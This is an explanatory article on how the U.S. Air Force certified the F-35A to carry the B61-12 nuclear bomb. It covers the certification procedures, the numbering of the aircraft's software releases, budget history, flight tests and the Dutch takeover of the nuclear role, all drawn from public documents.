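# Nuclear certification of the F-35A and its continuous software updates

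## What nuclear certification covers and how F-35 software is released

The F-35A Lightning II is the U.S. Air Force's version of the F-35, a single-seat, single-engine strike fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for three American services and for allied countries. On 12 October 2023 the Air Force certified it to carry the B61-12, a guided nuclear gravity bomb, in its internal weapon bays. This made the F-35A a dual-capable aircraft, meaning one equipped and certified to deliver both conventional and nuclear weapons. The certification became public in March 2024.

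Nuclear certification is the Air Force's finding that equipment, software, procedures, people and units may take part in nuclear operations. Without it, none of them may handle or operate a real weapon from the stockpile. Software needs certification just as hardware does, which matters for the F-35 because the programme planned to update the aircraft's software repeatedly.

### The four surety standards

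Nuclear surety is the collective term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon judges it against four standards. The wording that applied when the Air Force certified the F-35A appears in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). There must be "positive measures" (design features, safeguards and procedures) that:

1. keep a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or incident, or if a crew jettisons it;
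2. stop anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without emergency war orders or the direction of competent authority;
3. stop the same acts from happening by mistake, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. ensure adequate security for the weapons.

Prearming means configuring the weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that leads to a detonation. For the first standard, the Air Force counts the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a significant nuclear yield. It also grades risks on a matrix of probability, from one in ten to one in a trillion over a system's lifetime, and severity, from damage to a weapon to a full-scale nuclear detonation. The usual risk categories, from low to high, did not cover such outcomes, so the Air Force added "very high", "extreme" and "existential".

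On 17 December 2024 the Pentagon cancelled the directive behind these standards and replaced it with an instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The first three standards are almost unchanged. The fourth now calls for measures against unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized prearming, arming, launch or release. Digital means include access through hardware, firmware and software. The Department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* attributes the revision to weapon systems' growing reliance on digital technology, while the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no absolute assurance that the event will not occur.

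The new fourth standard has probably not replaced the old one yet, though that is an inference from publication dates. Under the instruction, changed standards take effect only after the Pentagon has published new implementing documents and the services have revised their own. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a short policy directive issued in January, implements the new instruction. But in July 2026 the Pentagon's index of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications* (the Department of Defense now uses the name Department of War), still listed the 2014 edition of the implementing manual, last changed in May 2021. That manual bases its policy on the cancelled directive, which the Air Force still cited when it amended its certification rules in March 2026. The F-35A's original certification is unaffected, because the old wording applied in 2023.

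### How a case opens

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) sets out the procedure. The Air Force last changed this instruction on 17 March 2026, mostly to update references and web addresses and add a tracking tool, so the steps are probably close to those that applied in October 2023.

A case begins when the program manager, the official responsible for developing, producing and sustaining the aircraft, writes a nuclear certification impact statement. The statement describes what the new system or modification does and gives the manager's assessment of which parts of the certification it could affect. It is due at least 45 days before the programme asks industry for proposals, or before an equivalent milestone. The same form is used for a new aircraft and for a software change to an existing one.

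The statement goes to a certification team at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, which passes it to the "process owners", the offices that each control one piece of the certification. If none of them finds that certification action is necessary, the team sends a "no impact" letter and the case closes, apart from any paperwork such as updating a list. If one of them does, the team drafts a basic certification requirements plan that names the tasks and the evidence. The program manager then works out how and when the programme will do each task, and every process owner concerned signs the result. The plan is specific to the project, and each revision needs new signatures.

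So the programme office, which also has a delivery schedule to keep, screens changes first. As a check, the weapons safety chief at the Air Force Safety Center also reviews modifications, new operating procedures and proposed tests to see whether they affect nuclear surety, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023). But an incomplete or inaccurate description of a change would weaken this review.

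### The four parts of design certification

Design certification covers the system itself, as opposed to the people who use it. It has four components, each with its own authority.

| Component | What the authority decides | Who grants it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatibility | Whether aircraft and bomb work together physically, functionally and in their expected environments | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, Surety and Certification Division |
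| Nuclear safety design | Whether hardware and software meet the nuclear safety criteria | Air Force Safety Center, Weapons Safety Division |
| Weapon system safety rules | Under what restrictions units may operate the system | Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Technical orders | Whether the written procedures are complete, accurate and safe | The agency that manages the technical orders concerned |

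**Compatibility.** Much of this work concerns the aircraft monitor and control system, the equipment on the aircraft that monitors the bomb and controls its safing, prearming, arming and fuzing. The Nuclear Weapons Center and Sandia National Laboratories, the Energy Department laboratory on the weapon side of the interface, decide together whether the system needs testing in a given case. Any tests must show that the system meets its specification and that the aircraft is electrically compatible with the weapon. Sandia keeps a controlled drawing for each pairing of aircraft and gravity bomb, recording how far the two are compatible and under what restrictions. Finally, the Center issues a Nuclear Compatibility Certification Statement, which the U.S. Air Force says "defines the nuclear compatibility certified configuration" of the aircraft. The approval therefore covers a particular configuration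 of the F-35A, not every configuration of the type.

To certify the nuclear safety design, the program manager submits a nuclear surety evaluation, a file of evidence that the design meets the Air Force's criteria. One manual contains the criteria for nuclear weapon systems in general, and another contains the criteria for their software. The Safety Center acts as an agency independent of the program. If the design meets every criterion, the Air Force considers that rigorous enough and asks for no further risk measures. If the design departs from a safety requirement and the program relies on an alternative measure, engineers must run a probabilistic risk assessment and show that the total risk is no worse than "high" on the risk matrix. The manager must also list each risk, its mitigation and the official who accepted the risk. An approval can carry restrictions, which also go into the technical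 orders.

**Weapon system safety rules** are operational restrictions meant to keep a weapon system within the four surety standards. The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group drafts them. Its permanent voting members come from Air Force headquarters and commands, the Energy Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and it adds others, such as U.S. European Command and NATO's military headquarters, when a study concerns their area. The chair votes only to break a tie, and the group stays in session until the voting members approve its report. The Under Secretary, who is above the Air Force, must then approve the rules. Until that happens, the U.S. Air Force forbids operational units to perform any nuclear operations. A favourable study by the group does not replace the Safety Center's design certification, even though the group also examines hardware and software.

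**Technical orders** are the manuals for loading, maintaining, testing and delivering the weapon. Some of their steps count as nuclear surety procedures, which crews must carry out exactly as written. Safety design certification aims partly to build enough safety into the equipment that few such steps are needed. A software release that changed a loading check or a cockpit sequence would presumably require changes to the manuals too, and so involve this fourth authority.

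### The first unit and the Master List

When the required design components are complete, the Nuclear Weapons Center can issue a design certification summary. The aircraft still may not support nuclear operations until it has operational certification, which is the responsibility of the command that will fly it. The command qualifies a unit's personnel for the mission, puts them through the personnel reliability programme that screens people for nuclear duty, and trains them in nuclear surety. The last step is an initial nuclear surety inspection, which must result in a rating of "Ready".

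The U.S. Air Force defines nuclear certification as design certification plus the operational certification of one unit. Each later unit undergoes its own initial inspection before it counts as nuclear capable, but the weapon system is already certified by then. On a strict reading of this definition, a nuclear certification dated October 2023 would imply that one F-35A unit had completed its operational certification by that date.

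The result goes into the Master Nuclear Certification List, a database that is the sole authority on the status of nuclear-certified weapon systems, support equipment, software and facilities. An entry marked "Nuclear" may support nuclear operations, while one marked "Design" has passed only the design part of certification and may not. The Nuclear Weapons Center updates the list on the last duty day of each month, or sooner if operations require it, and commands must check the changes against their units' work at least monthly. Access requires a government network and an identity card with a cryptographic credential. NATO host nations cannot log in and instead get an extract as a spreadsheet. Outsiders therefore cannot look up which F-35 software the list covers, and most public reasoning about that question has to start from other documents.

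### What an F-35 release is

An F-35 release is a complete version of the software for the aircraft's mission computers, which the programme sends to squadrons under a single number. The best public account of the release numbers comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reports on major weapons independently of the programmes that buy them. *F-35 Lightning II*, the F-35 chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025, focuses mainly on two releases, 30R08 and 40R02.

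The first two digits show which computers the software runs on. Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2), the older set, runs the 30-series. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), the newer set, runs the 40-series, and version 41R01 is to follow for aircraft with further hardware changes. The last two digits count upward within a series. Digits after a point identify the iterations leading to a finished release. Version 30R06, for example, went through seven iterations, from 30R06.01 to 30R06.042. Simulator versions have an S in place of the R, so the model of an aircraft with 30R08 is called 30S08.

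TR-3 is a hardware upgrade that replaces the main mission computers, the aircraft memory system and the cockpit displays. Many of the planned new capabilities depend on it. The initial 40-series software was supposed to reproduce on the new computers what the 30-series already did on the old ones, so the programme has been maintaining two lines of software in parallel. DOT&E counted 158 F-35s delivered in the TR-3 configuration by the end of September 2025. If certification attaches to a configuration, TR-2 and TR-3 aircraft count as two, because their core computers and software differ even where the pilot is meant to have the same functions.

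A "block" is a package of capabilities that may take several releases to deliver. The F-35's original development phase ended in 2018 with the Block 3F standard. Block 4, the modernisation programme that followed, consists of many hardware and software upgrades. The programme intended to deliver them in increments through agile development, which involves small steps, early testing and frequent correction. Releases for both sets of computers carry parts of Block 4. "30R07" therefore identifies the software on an aircraft, at least for the fielded version, while "Block 4" indicates very little about which software is on board.

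Each software release goes through repeated rounds of flight testing before it reaches the squadrons. The contractor's developers build an iteration, and developmental test pilots fly it first. A joint American, British and Australian operational test team then tests it. The team flies immature versions in small, tightly controlled events to characterise one new capability or confirm one repair, and may also take them into large exercises with other aircraft. The dedicated operational tests come last and consist of full mission scenarios against simulated air and ground threats. They generally use the final version in the series, which is the one meant for the field. When testers find faults, the developers produce another iteration, a cycle DOT&E calls "fly-fix-fly". Its chapter includes no nuclear certification step and no nuclear weapon among the tests it describes. This is not evidence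 that the step is missing, because the Air Force runs certification through other offices and closes much of the paperwork to the public. But it does mean that the public records of software releases and nuclear certifications barely overlap.

The programme planned to field 30R06 in April 2021, 30R07 in May 2022 and 30R08 in March 2023. A squadron would thus have received three complete software loads within two years, each replacing the one before it. The Air Force certifies an aircraft in a fixed configuration, and any later change that alters the certification status sends the system back to the identification phase, which produces the impact statement. A new release replaces part of what the examiners approved. The Air Force can keep its nuclear aircraft on an old release while the rest of the fleet moves on, or it can extend the certification to each new release. Extending it takes little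 work only if engineers can show, for each release, that nothing the bomb depends on has changed.

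## 2000s to 2018: planning a nuclear role for an aircraft with frequent software releases

The Air Force asked for a nuclear F-35 in the 2000s, long before anyone planned to update the aircraft's software continually. The plan for small, frequent releases got its name in 2017 or early 2018. Separate budget projects paid for the two efforts, but Lockheed Martin did much of the nuclear work under the contracts for the general upgrade.

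### The requirement and the plan for Blocks 4A and 4B

The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 Squadrons* (2015), one of the service's annual budget justifications to Congress, traces the nuclear requirement to a memorandum from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the Pentagon panel that approves what the services ask of new weapons. The memorandum's number, JROCM 091-03, suggests that it dates from 2003. It led to a change in the F-35's operational requirements document, which then required the F-35A's design to incorporate dual capability.

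The requirements document called for the nuclear role in the first block upgrade after initial development, which meant Block 4. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 Squadrons* (2014), the justification for the fiscal 2015 budget, divided the work between two increments, citing "extensive certification requirements". Planning and design would begin in Block 4A, and testing and certification would continue in Block 4B. Engineering on the two increments was to run from fiscal 2016 to 2019, followed by test flights in 2020 and 2021 and entry into service in 2022.

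This plan suited software that arrives in large blocks. Engineers could design the nuclear functions in one increment, and the certifying offices could examine them in the next. The 2014 description of the nuclear project covers only the work up to certification.

Congress held the work back at first. For fiscal 2014, the Air Force requested $33 million for Block 4 and the B61 together and received $3 million. Congress cut $23 million because it considered Block 4 ahead of need, and another $10 million for the B61 because there was no approved capability development document, which defines what an upgrade must do. The $3 million was for planning that document, which the Council did not approve until March 2017.

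In February 2015 the Air Force argued that nuclear certification had to start immediately because earlier aircraft had taken so long to certify that a later start would miss national and alliance commitments. It scheduled certification from the last quarter of fiscal 2015 to the last quarter of fiscal 2020. It also planned flights in 2015, before the B61-12's designers had finished, to check that conditions aboard the F-35A suited the bomb. In the project description, the Air Force now promised initial certification on "the earliest feasible increment", but the same document's overview still had the old wording about 4A and 4B.

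Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, then head of the F-35 programme, did not expect the nuclear capability until the mid-2020s. In Air Force Magazine's *Only USAF Making F-35 Dual-Capable*, he attributed the delay to the bomb, which was still in development, rather than to the jet. He also said that no other F-35 user had a nuclear requirement. That probably explains why the Air Force alone budgeted for the nuclear work, while the other services and partner countries shared the cost of Block 4.

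### How C2D2 replaced the two-year plan

By May 2017 the programme had replaced Blocks 4A and 4B with four sub-blocks, 4.1 to 4.4. Under the plan in the U.S. Air Force's *F-35 Squadrons* (2017), new capabilities would arrive every two years and new computer hardware every four. The plan gives both fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2021 as the due date for the first sub-block. Design, testing and certification for the nuclear role would now "continue throughout Block 4". If certification took the five years scheduled in 2015, at least two sets of new capabilities would arrive during that time.

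The U.S. Navy's *F-35C C2D2* (2018), a budget paper dated February 2018, has a line titled Continuous Capability Development and Delivery, or C2D2. Another budget paper for the same year, the U.S. Navy's *Joint Strike Fighter Follow On Mod (FoM)*, uses the new name for a project within a line that still has the old name, Follow-on Modernization. The name in the budget papers therefore changed between May 2017 and February 2018. Formal planning took longer, and in February 2019 officials were still adding a section on C2D2 to the F-35's acquisition strategy.

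The budget papers do not explain why the programme switched from two-year packages to small releases. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 C2D2* (2019) gives the purpose as providing incremental improvements to maintain air dominance against evolving threats, but the Air Force had used almost the same words for the two-year plan in 2017. Judging by the design of C2D2, a likely motive was speed, since with small releases a finished function or repair need not wait for the rest of a two-year package.

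People often say that C2D2 promised a release every six months, but the U.S. Air Force gave no interval in its 2019 description of C2D2 or in the accompanying acquisition strategy. At that pace, squadrons would have received four releases in the time the 2017 plan allowed for one. The planned fielding dates for 30R06, 30R07 and 30R08 were thirteen and ten months apart, so the programme was not keeping to a six-month interval by then.

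"Agile" had a fairly limited meaning for the aircraft itself. The fiscal 2020 plan was to continue "Agile development of capabilities" through developmental flight tests, but the project kept the formal stages of a conventional weapons project. Block 4 had a system requirements review and a preliminary design review, and the new TR-3 computers had to pass a critical design review. DOT&E later described the arrangement as an "agile acquisition framework".

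The Air Force went further with the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the ground system that squadrons use for maintenance records, spare parts and mission planning. A trial project was using DevOps, which combines software development and operations, to send ALIS updates to the fleet quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 Squadrons* (2019) included a plan to move ALIS to a "pure Agile DevOps development framework", but there was no similar goal for the software on the aircraft itself.

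Testing remained expensive under C2D2. The services and partner countries planned to spend $1,783 million on the program in fiscal 2020. Of this, $601 million was for test and evaluation, including work on the test aircraft, and $622 million was for planning and engineering Block 4. The Air Force's share of the total was $694 million.

### The budget for the nuclear work

The nuclear work had its own budget project, "JSF Dual Capable Aircraft", by March 2014 at the latest. The Air Force had spent $9.7 million on it before fiscal 2015 and budgeted $15.6 million for that year. The March 2014 budget showed no money for the years after that. The later budgets contained these sums, in millions of dollars:

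| Fiscal year | Budget of February 2015 | Budget of May 2017 | Budget of February 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 5.0 | 5.0 | |
| 2017 | 25.8 | 25.7 | |
| 2018 | 27.8 | 35.1 | 34.1 |
| 2019 | 37.7 | 47.0 | 77.4 |
| 2020 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| 2021 | | 67.0 | 106.3 |
| 2022 | | 62.6 | 45.3 |
| 2023 | | | 11.6 |
| 2024 | | | 11.9 |

Between May 2017 and February 2019, planned spending on the nuclear project for fiscal 2019 to 2022 grew by a third, from $226 million to $300 million. Including earlier spending, the total under the 2019 plan was about $406 million through fiscal 2024. *GAO Recommends Harder Look at F-35A Upgrade Costs* (Leone, 2020) cites a similar total from the following year's budget, about $410 million through fiscal 2025. These sums are small compared with Block 4 spending, and in fiscal 2020 the nuclear project cost about a tenth of the Air Force's own share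 of C2D2.

The $71.3 million for fiscal 2020 included $32.2 million for Lockheed Martin to take the nuclear capability through developmental testing. Another $17 million was for certifying the combination of aircraft and bomb, and $4.9 million was for the office in charge of the bomb's guided tail kit. The Nuclear Weapons Center and the Safety Center were to share $1.4 million.

The remaining $15.8 million was for "delta certification", which means certifying the differences between a new configuration and one already examined. The U.S. Air Force needed it for two production batches, because Lot 14 aircraft would have additional nuclear hardware and software and Lot 15 aircraft would have the TR-3 computers. This work was to run from the third quarter of fiscal 2019 to the end of fiscal 2024. The planned start was about four and a half years before the Air Force granted the original certification.

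The 2019 budget would also pay for the work needed to "field and maintain" the nuclear capability "throughout post-SDD block upgrades", meaning upgrades after the initial development phase (SDD). This is the clearest sign that planners expected later upgrades to affect the certification. But the Air Force named only the two production batches for delta certification, and both involved new hardware. The project's description, plans and cost tables do not mention regression testing, and no budget line funds checks of each new software release.

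The project's later funding may have included money for such checks. The Air Force planned to spend about $12 million a year in fiscal 2023 and 2024 and listed the cost after that as "continuing", so the project was not due to end with the first certification. The general C2D2 budget for laboratories and test aircraft may also have covered some regression tests. The public figures are not detailed enough to confirm either possibility.

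### Whether the nuclear role depends on Block 4

As far back as the available records go, the budget listed the nuclear work separately from the common Block 4 work. In the fiscal 2020 budget, the Air Force separated them further by moving the common Block 4 money to a new C2D2 line and leaving the nuclear project in the old one, among requirements that only the Air Force had. The Department of Defense also listed Block 4 and dual-capable aircraft as separate items when it updated the F-35's cost baseline in March 2019.

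Congress also treated Block 4 and the dual-capable aircraft as separate matters. Legislation summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2018) limited spending on Block 4 until the Pentagon delivered a report with the basic elements of a baseline. Another provision required notice to the defence committees if any action by Congress would delay the dual-capable aircraft.

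The contracting plans, however, moved closer to Block 4. In 2014 and 2015 the Air Force planned to buy the nuclear work through a cost-type contract and did not mention sharing one with Block 4. By 2019 it intended to use the contracts for "the overall Block 4 F-35 C2D2 effort", and the main development tasks had titles such as "Block 4 Phase 2.3 - DCA to DT Complete". The Air Force also moved $14.7 million from the nuclear project to the common F-35 project in fiscal 2017. No document in this series records a date when the engineering of the nuclear role was separated from Block 4.

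This mixed history explains why two accounts from 2024 conflict. Jennings, in *Luftwaffe welcomes F-35 nuclear certification*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that the F-35A had received its B61-12 capability as part of the wider Block 4 and C2D2 upgrade. In Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb*, however, an Air Force spokesperson said that the aircraft does not require Block 4 to use the weapon and that the B61-12 is compatible with any F-35 certified as a dual-capable aircraft.

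The budget documents support Jennings on where the nuclear capability came from. The requirement placed it in the first upgrade after initial development, and Lockheed Martin developed it under Block 4 contracts. The documents also support the spokesperson if "Block 4" means the full set of upgrades. Lockheed Martin was to finish the hardware and software for the initial nuclear certification in fiscal 2020, but many Block 4 capabilities needed TR-3 computers, the first of which were not due on the production line until fiscal 2023.

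Under the same schedule, the Air Force planned an initial certification first and treated the TR-3 aircraft of Lot 15 as a later delta. That order counts against a stronger claim in the press. Leone described Block 4 as the software upgrade that would make the F-35A nuclear-capable and added that an aircraft must have TR-3 to accept it. If both statements were true, no F-35A with the older TR-2 computers could carry the bomb.

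The spokesperson's statement is less informative than it sounds, because any F-35 that the Air Force has certified for the bomb is compatible with it by definition. The statement does not identify the certified software release or establish whether that release included parts of Block 4, as 30-series releases do. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighter units, told Breaking Defense that it expected all the service's F-35As to be in a nuclear-certified configuration eventually, whatever their production lot. The Air Force would then have to keep certifications for both the TR-2 and the TR-3 computers, unless it first replaced the older TR-2 throughout the fleet.

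## 2017 to 2024: testing and certifying the F-35A with the B61-12

Developmental tests of the bomb on the F-35A began at about the time the programme adopted C2D2. The fullest public account is *F-35 Dual Capable Aircraft Team Meets Goals Ahead of Schedule* (2022), a press release from the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all its users. The tests lasted three years and ended in 2020, so they probably began in late 2017 or early 2018. The office issued the release because the team had won an award, and it took some of the figures from the award citation. This is more reason for caution about the praise than about simple counts of flights and hours.

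### Developmental tests to the end of 2020

The campaign consisted of 87 flights and 198 flight hours. In 2020, the F-35 Integrated Test Force at Edwards Air Force Base in California collected 492 test points for nuclear certification in nine ground tests and 19 flight tests. A test point is a planned set of conditions, such as a particular speed, altitude and manoeuvre, under which engineers record how the aircraft and weapon behave.

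According to the programme office, the campaign provided the evidence for safe carriage and separation. Safe carriage means the bomb can be carried in the bay through the vibration, temperatures and forces of flight without damage to itself or the aircraft. Safe separation means it drops clear of the bay without hitting the aircraft.

The campaign probably also tested communication between the aircraft and the bomb. The B61-12 can fall ballistically, like an older bomb, or steer itself with a tail kit that uses inertial navigation. An inertial system calculates its position from a known starting point, so the aircraft presumably has to supply that point and the target before release. In 2022 the Air Force had no plans to let F-16s or Tornados use the tail kit's guidance, although both were to carry the bomb. This suggests that guidance needs something from the aircraft that those older aircraft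 do not provide. A guided drop that hits its target is therefore evidence that the F-35A's software sent the right data on that occasion.

Flight tests are much weaker evidence that the software will never do something it should not, such as prearming or releasing a bomb by mistake. If a fault has the same probability p on every flight, the chance of 87 flights without a fault is (1 − p)^87, which is 5% when p is about 3.4%. A perfect record over 87 flights would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only fault rates above about one flight in 30. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the Air Force would need about three million flights without a fault, and its risk matrix includes probabilities far smaller than one in a million. Evidence that the software will not prearm or release a bomb by mistake therefore has to come mainly from analysis of the design and tests of the software on the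 ground.

The test results also apply to the software on the aircraft at the time. If a later release changed the code that opens the bay doors or passes data to the bomb, the earlier drops would still be good evidence about the airflow around the bay and how the bomb falls, because the shapes of the aircraft and bomb would be the same. They would not show that the new code works.

### The demonstration of 21 September 2021

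The last drops before certification took place at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada, which Sandia operates. An Air Force photo caption in The Aviationist's *The F-35A Released B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies Completing Final Flight Test* (2021) dates them to 21 September 2021. Two F-35As from Nellis Air Force Base, about 160 miles away, released two inert B61-12 joint test assemblies at different altitudes and airspeeds. These are versions of the bomb that have no nuclear explosive and carry instruments to record and transmit data. The two drops were the last of ten guided releases of B61-12 test bombs from the F-35A, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *F-35A Completes Key Milestone with release of B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies (JTAs)* (2021).

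The programme office called the event a full weapon system demonstration and compared it to a graduation. The pilots came from the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, an operational test unit of Air Combat Command, whereas the earlier campaign had been developmental testing. In the Air Force article *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone*, Heflin described the event as the first release of the most representative B61-12 test bomb from an operationally representative F-35A. At least some of the other eight guided releases must therefore have used less realistic bombs or aircraft. An operationally representative aircraft would normally have software close to what squadrons use, but Heflin did not name the version.

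The flights for the F-35A's initial certification ended before its design certification was complete. The programme office said in October 2021 that the aircraft was "not yet fully certified", and in February 2022 its team was still working towards design certification. Several publications mistook the end of the flights for the end of design certification. Janes (2021) reported that the Air Force had completed the design certification process, and The War Zone's *Dutch F-35s Gain Nuclear Strike Mission "Initial Certification"* repeated the mistake two years later.

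### The review and the promise to NATO

After the demonstration, officials from the Defense and Energy Departments began analysing the data. They had to establish that the tests had met every requirement and that the bomb performed safely and reliably on the F-35A in all phases of operation. The certification came just over two years after the last drop. The review of flight data probably took only part of that time, since the Air Force also had to complete the rest of design certification and then certify a unit.

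Sixteen government and industry organisations took part in the certification effort, which lasted more than ten years, as Russ Goemaere, a spokesman for the programme office, told Breaking Defense. The office did not list all sixteen. In 2022 it had named the main ones:

- on the Defense Department side, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Air Force headquarters, the Nuclear Weapons Center, the Safety Center, Air Combat Command and U.S. Air Forces in Europe;
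- on the Energy Department side, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, and its laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos;
- in industry, Lockheed Martin and the Boeing site in St. Charles. Boeing builds the bomb's tail kit.

Goemaere also said that no other new fighter or bomber had reached this status since the early 1990s. Over those roughly thirty years, software had become a far larger part of a fighter.

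Lieutenant Colonel Jason Shirley, who led the programme office's nuclear team, said in 2022 that the Secretary of Defense had promised NATO operational certification by January 2024. To meet that deadline, the office brought its target for design certification forward by a year, to January 2023. The original target must have been January 2024, which would have left U.S. Air Forces in Europe no time to train for the mission, because Shirley expected the training to start only after design certification. Finishing the developmental tests a year early made the new date feasible.

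It is unclear whether the programme met the January 2023 target, because the 2024 announcement gave a date for the complete certification but not for the design part. The programme office described the result as "ahead of schedule". The certification came almost three months before the NATO deadline, but about three years late by the Air Force's February 2015 schedule.

### What the Air Force certified in October 2023

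The United States operationally certified the F-35A on 12 October 2023. Breaking Defense disclosed the certification on 8 March 2024, almost five months later and after the deadline promised to NATO had passed. European Security & Defence's *F-35 certified for nukes* (2024) gives the same dates.

The certification covers only the F-35A, not the F-35B, which can land vertically, or the F-35C, which flies from aircraft carriers. The B61-12 is the only nuclear weapon that the F-35A may carry, so the aircraft was not allowed to carry the older B61s then in Europe.

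Goemaere also said that, among American F-35As, only those at designated units were "both design and operationally certified", but he did not name the units. The War Zone suggested that the 48th Fighter Wing at RAF Lakenheath in England was one of them. This is plausible, since Shirley had said that the training would take place under U.S. Air Forces in Europe, but the American statements do not confirm it.

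Hans Kristensen, who directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, gave a different account. In a post that The War Zone quoted, he wrote that the F-35A had passed design certification and that nuclear units in Europe would now begin training for the operational part. Goemaere's account is more likely to be correct for the first unit, because he spoke for the office that manages the aircraft and the Air Force's definition of nuclear certification requires one unit to have finished the operational part. Kristensen's account may still have been accurate for units that had yet to train.

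Official statements are also not fully consistent about how many F-35As will be able to carry the bomb. In 2021 and 2022, the Air Force and the programme office said that only units with a nuclear mission would get the hardware and personnel needed for nuclear-capable F-35s. By 2024, Air Combat Command expected the whole F-35A fleet to qualify eventually. The War Zone reconciled these statements by suggesting that all the jets might qualify, but only some squadrons would have the training, the facilities and access to the bombs. That explanation works if the "hardware" in the earlier statements meant mainly equipment at the base, but if it meant parts of the aircraft, the plan had changed. The number of aircraft matters for software because a certified configuration across the whole fleet would restrict many more of them to releases that the nuclear authorities have approved.

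### Which software the certification covers

The American and Dutch announcements do not name the software release that the Air Force certified. The omission appears deliberate. Goemaere told Breaking Defense that U.S. policy forbids releasing information about dual-capable aircraft among NATO partners, and the Master Nuclear Certification List is not public.

In October 2023 the designated American units were almost certainly flying TR-2 aircraft with 30-series software, because customers did not receive the first aircraft with TR-3 computers until July 2024. Those deliveries ended a pause of about a year in deliveries of new aircraft, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Jaarlijkse voortgangsrapportage 2024*, an annual report to parliament on buying the F-35.

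Which 30-series release the Air Force certified can only be guessed. 30R06 was due to be fielded five months before the demonstration at Tonopah, and 30R07 eight months after it. If the Air Force certified the software that flew in the demonstration, it was most likely 30R06. But planned dates can slip, and the test aircraft may have carried a special version. The certifying offices may also have accepted a later release after checking on the ground that its changes did not affect the bomb. In that case, the Air Force would have applied flight evidence from one release to another before the first certification was complete.

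### NATO and the Netherlands

The F-35 programme's acquisition report dates NATO's certification to November 2023, a month after the American one. That month, Johan van Deventer, then head of the Dutch Air Combat Command, wrote on X that an American team had inspected his command that week and found it "Ready for Operations". He said this gave the Dutch their "initial certification for the deterrence mission with the F-35", in the machine translation that The War Zone published.

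The wording resembles the "Ready" rating that an American unit must earn in its initial nuclear surety inspection, so Van Deventer was probably reporting the Dutch equivalent of that inspection. It is unknown whether the acquisition report counts the same event as NATO's certification, and the matching month is only weak evidence that it does.

The Dutch F-35s took over the nuclear mission some time after initial certification. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Jaarlijkse voortgangsrapportage 2023*, a planning table leaves the dual-capable role with the F-16 through 2023 and moves it to the F-35 in 2024. On 30 May 2024, the ministry announced in *F-35 to take over nuclear role of the Netherlands within NATO* that the F-35 would fully take over the role from 1 June, making the Netherlands the first European country to switch to the F-35 for this purpose. One squadron at Volkel Air Base performs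 the role. The ministry's report for 2024 also gives 1 June in its summary, but a later chapter puts the handover in May. The June date is more reliable because it matches the announcement.

The War Zone's *Dutch F-35s Take On A Full Nuclear Role* argued that the jets had probably been ready for nuclear missions since early 2024. The Dutch had expected to declare full operational capability by then, meaning that the F-35 could do everything the F-16 had done. They did not declare it until 26 September 2024, when the air force listed NATO's nuclear deterrent among the F-35's tasks in a declaration quoted by Janes. The earlier expected date is therefore no evidence that the nuclear role began before June.

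The Dutch case shows that an F-35A does not need TR-3 computers to carry the bomb, a point the American statements left open. The Netherlands received its first forty aircraft in the TR-2 configuration, and its first TR-3 aircraft did not arrive until March 2025, so every Dutch F-35 was a TR-2 aircraft when the type took over the nuclear role. Leone's description of TR-3 as a requirement for the nuclear upgrade therefore cannot be right, at least for the version in service in 2024.

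The Dutch government has been no more open about the certification than the American one. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dobbe (SP) aan de Ministers van Defensie* (2024) records a written exchange from June 2024 in the lower house of parliament. Dobbe, a Socialist member, asked whether the F-35 was certified only for the B61-12. Defence minister Kajsa Ollongren confirmed that the F-35 had fully taken over the nuclear role but declined, on security grounds, to give operational details of the certification. The government would presumably give the same reply to a question about the software release. Breaking Defense had published the answer to Dobbe's question three months before she asked it.

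### The stockpile flight tests of August 2025

An F-35 dropped inert B61-12s at Tonopah again between 19 and 21 August 2025. The F-35 had already completed ten guided B61-12 releases by September 2021, so press claims that the August drops were the first are wrong. The confusion probably comes from the Tonopah range's website, where Sandia National Laboratories called the event the first B61-12 *stockpile flight test* on F-35. Sandia Lab News' *B61-12 flight tests yield positive results* called the August tests the only ones of that kind.

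Certification tests check whether a new pairing of aircraft and bomb works, while stockpile flight tests check whether weapons in the arsenal remain safe and reliable, and support the yearly assessments by the NNSA's laboratories. The NNSA completed the B61-12 life extension programme in late 2024, so these tests came after the bomb had moved from development into the stockpile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Dropped Inert Nukes in Flight Tests* explains that technicians replace the nuclear components with telemetry equipment, and that military personnel practise the procedures for handling a real weapon. The magazine also wrote that testing had continued until October 2023. That may be true of the certification work as a whole, but the programme office had declared the flight testing complete in 2021.

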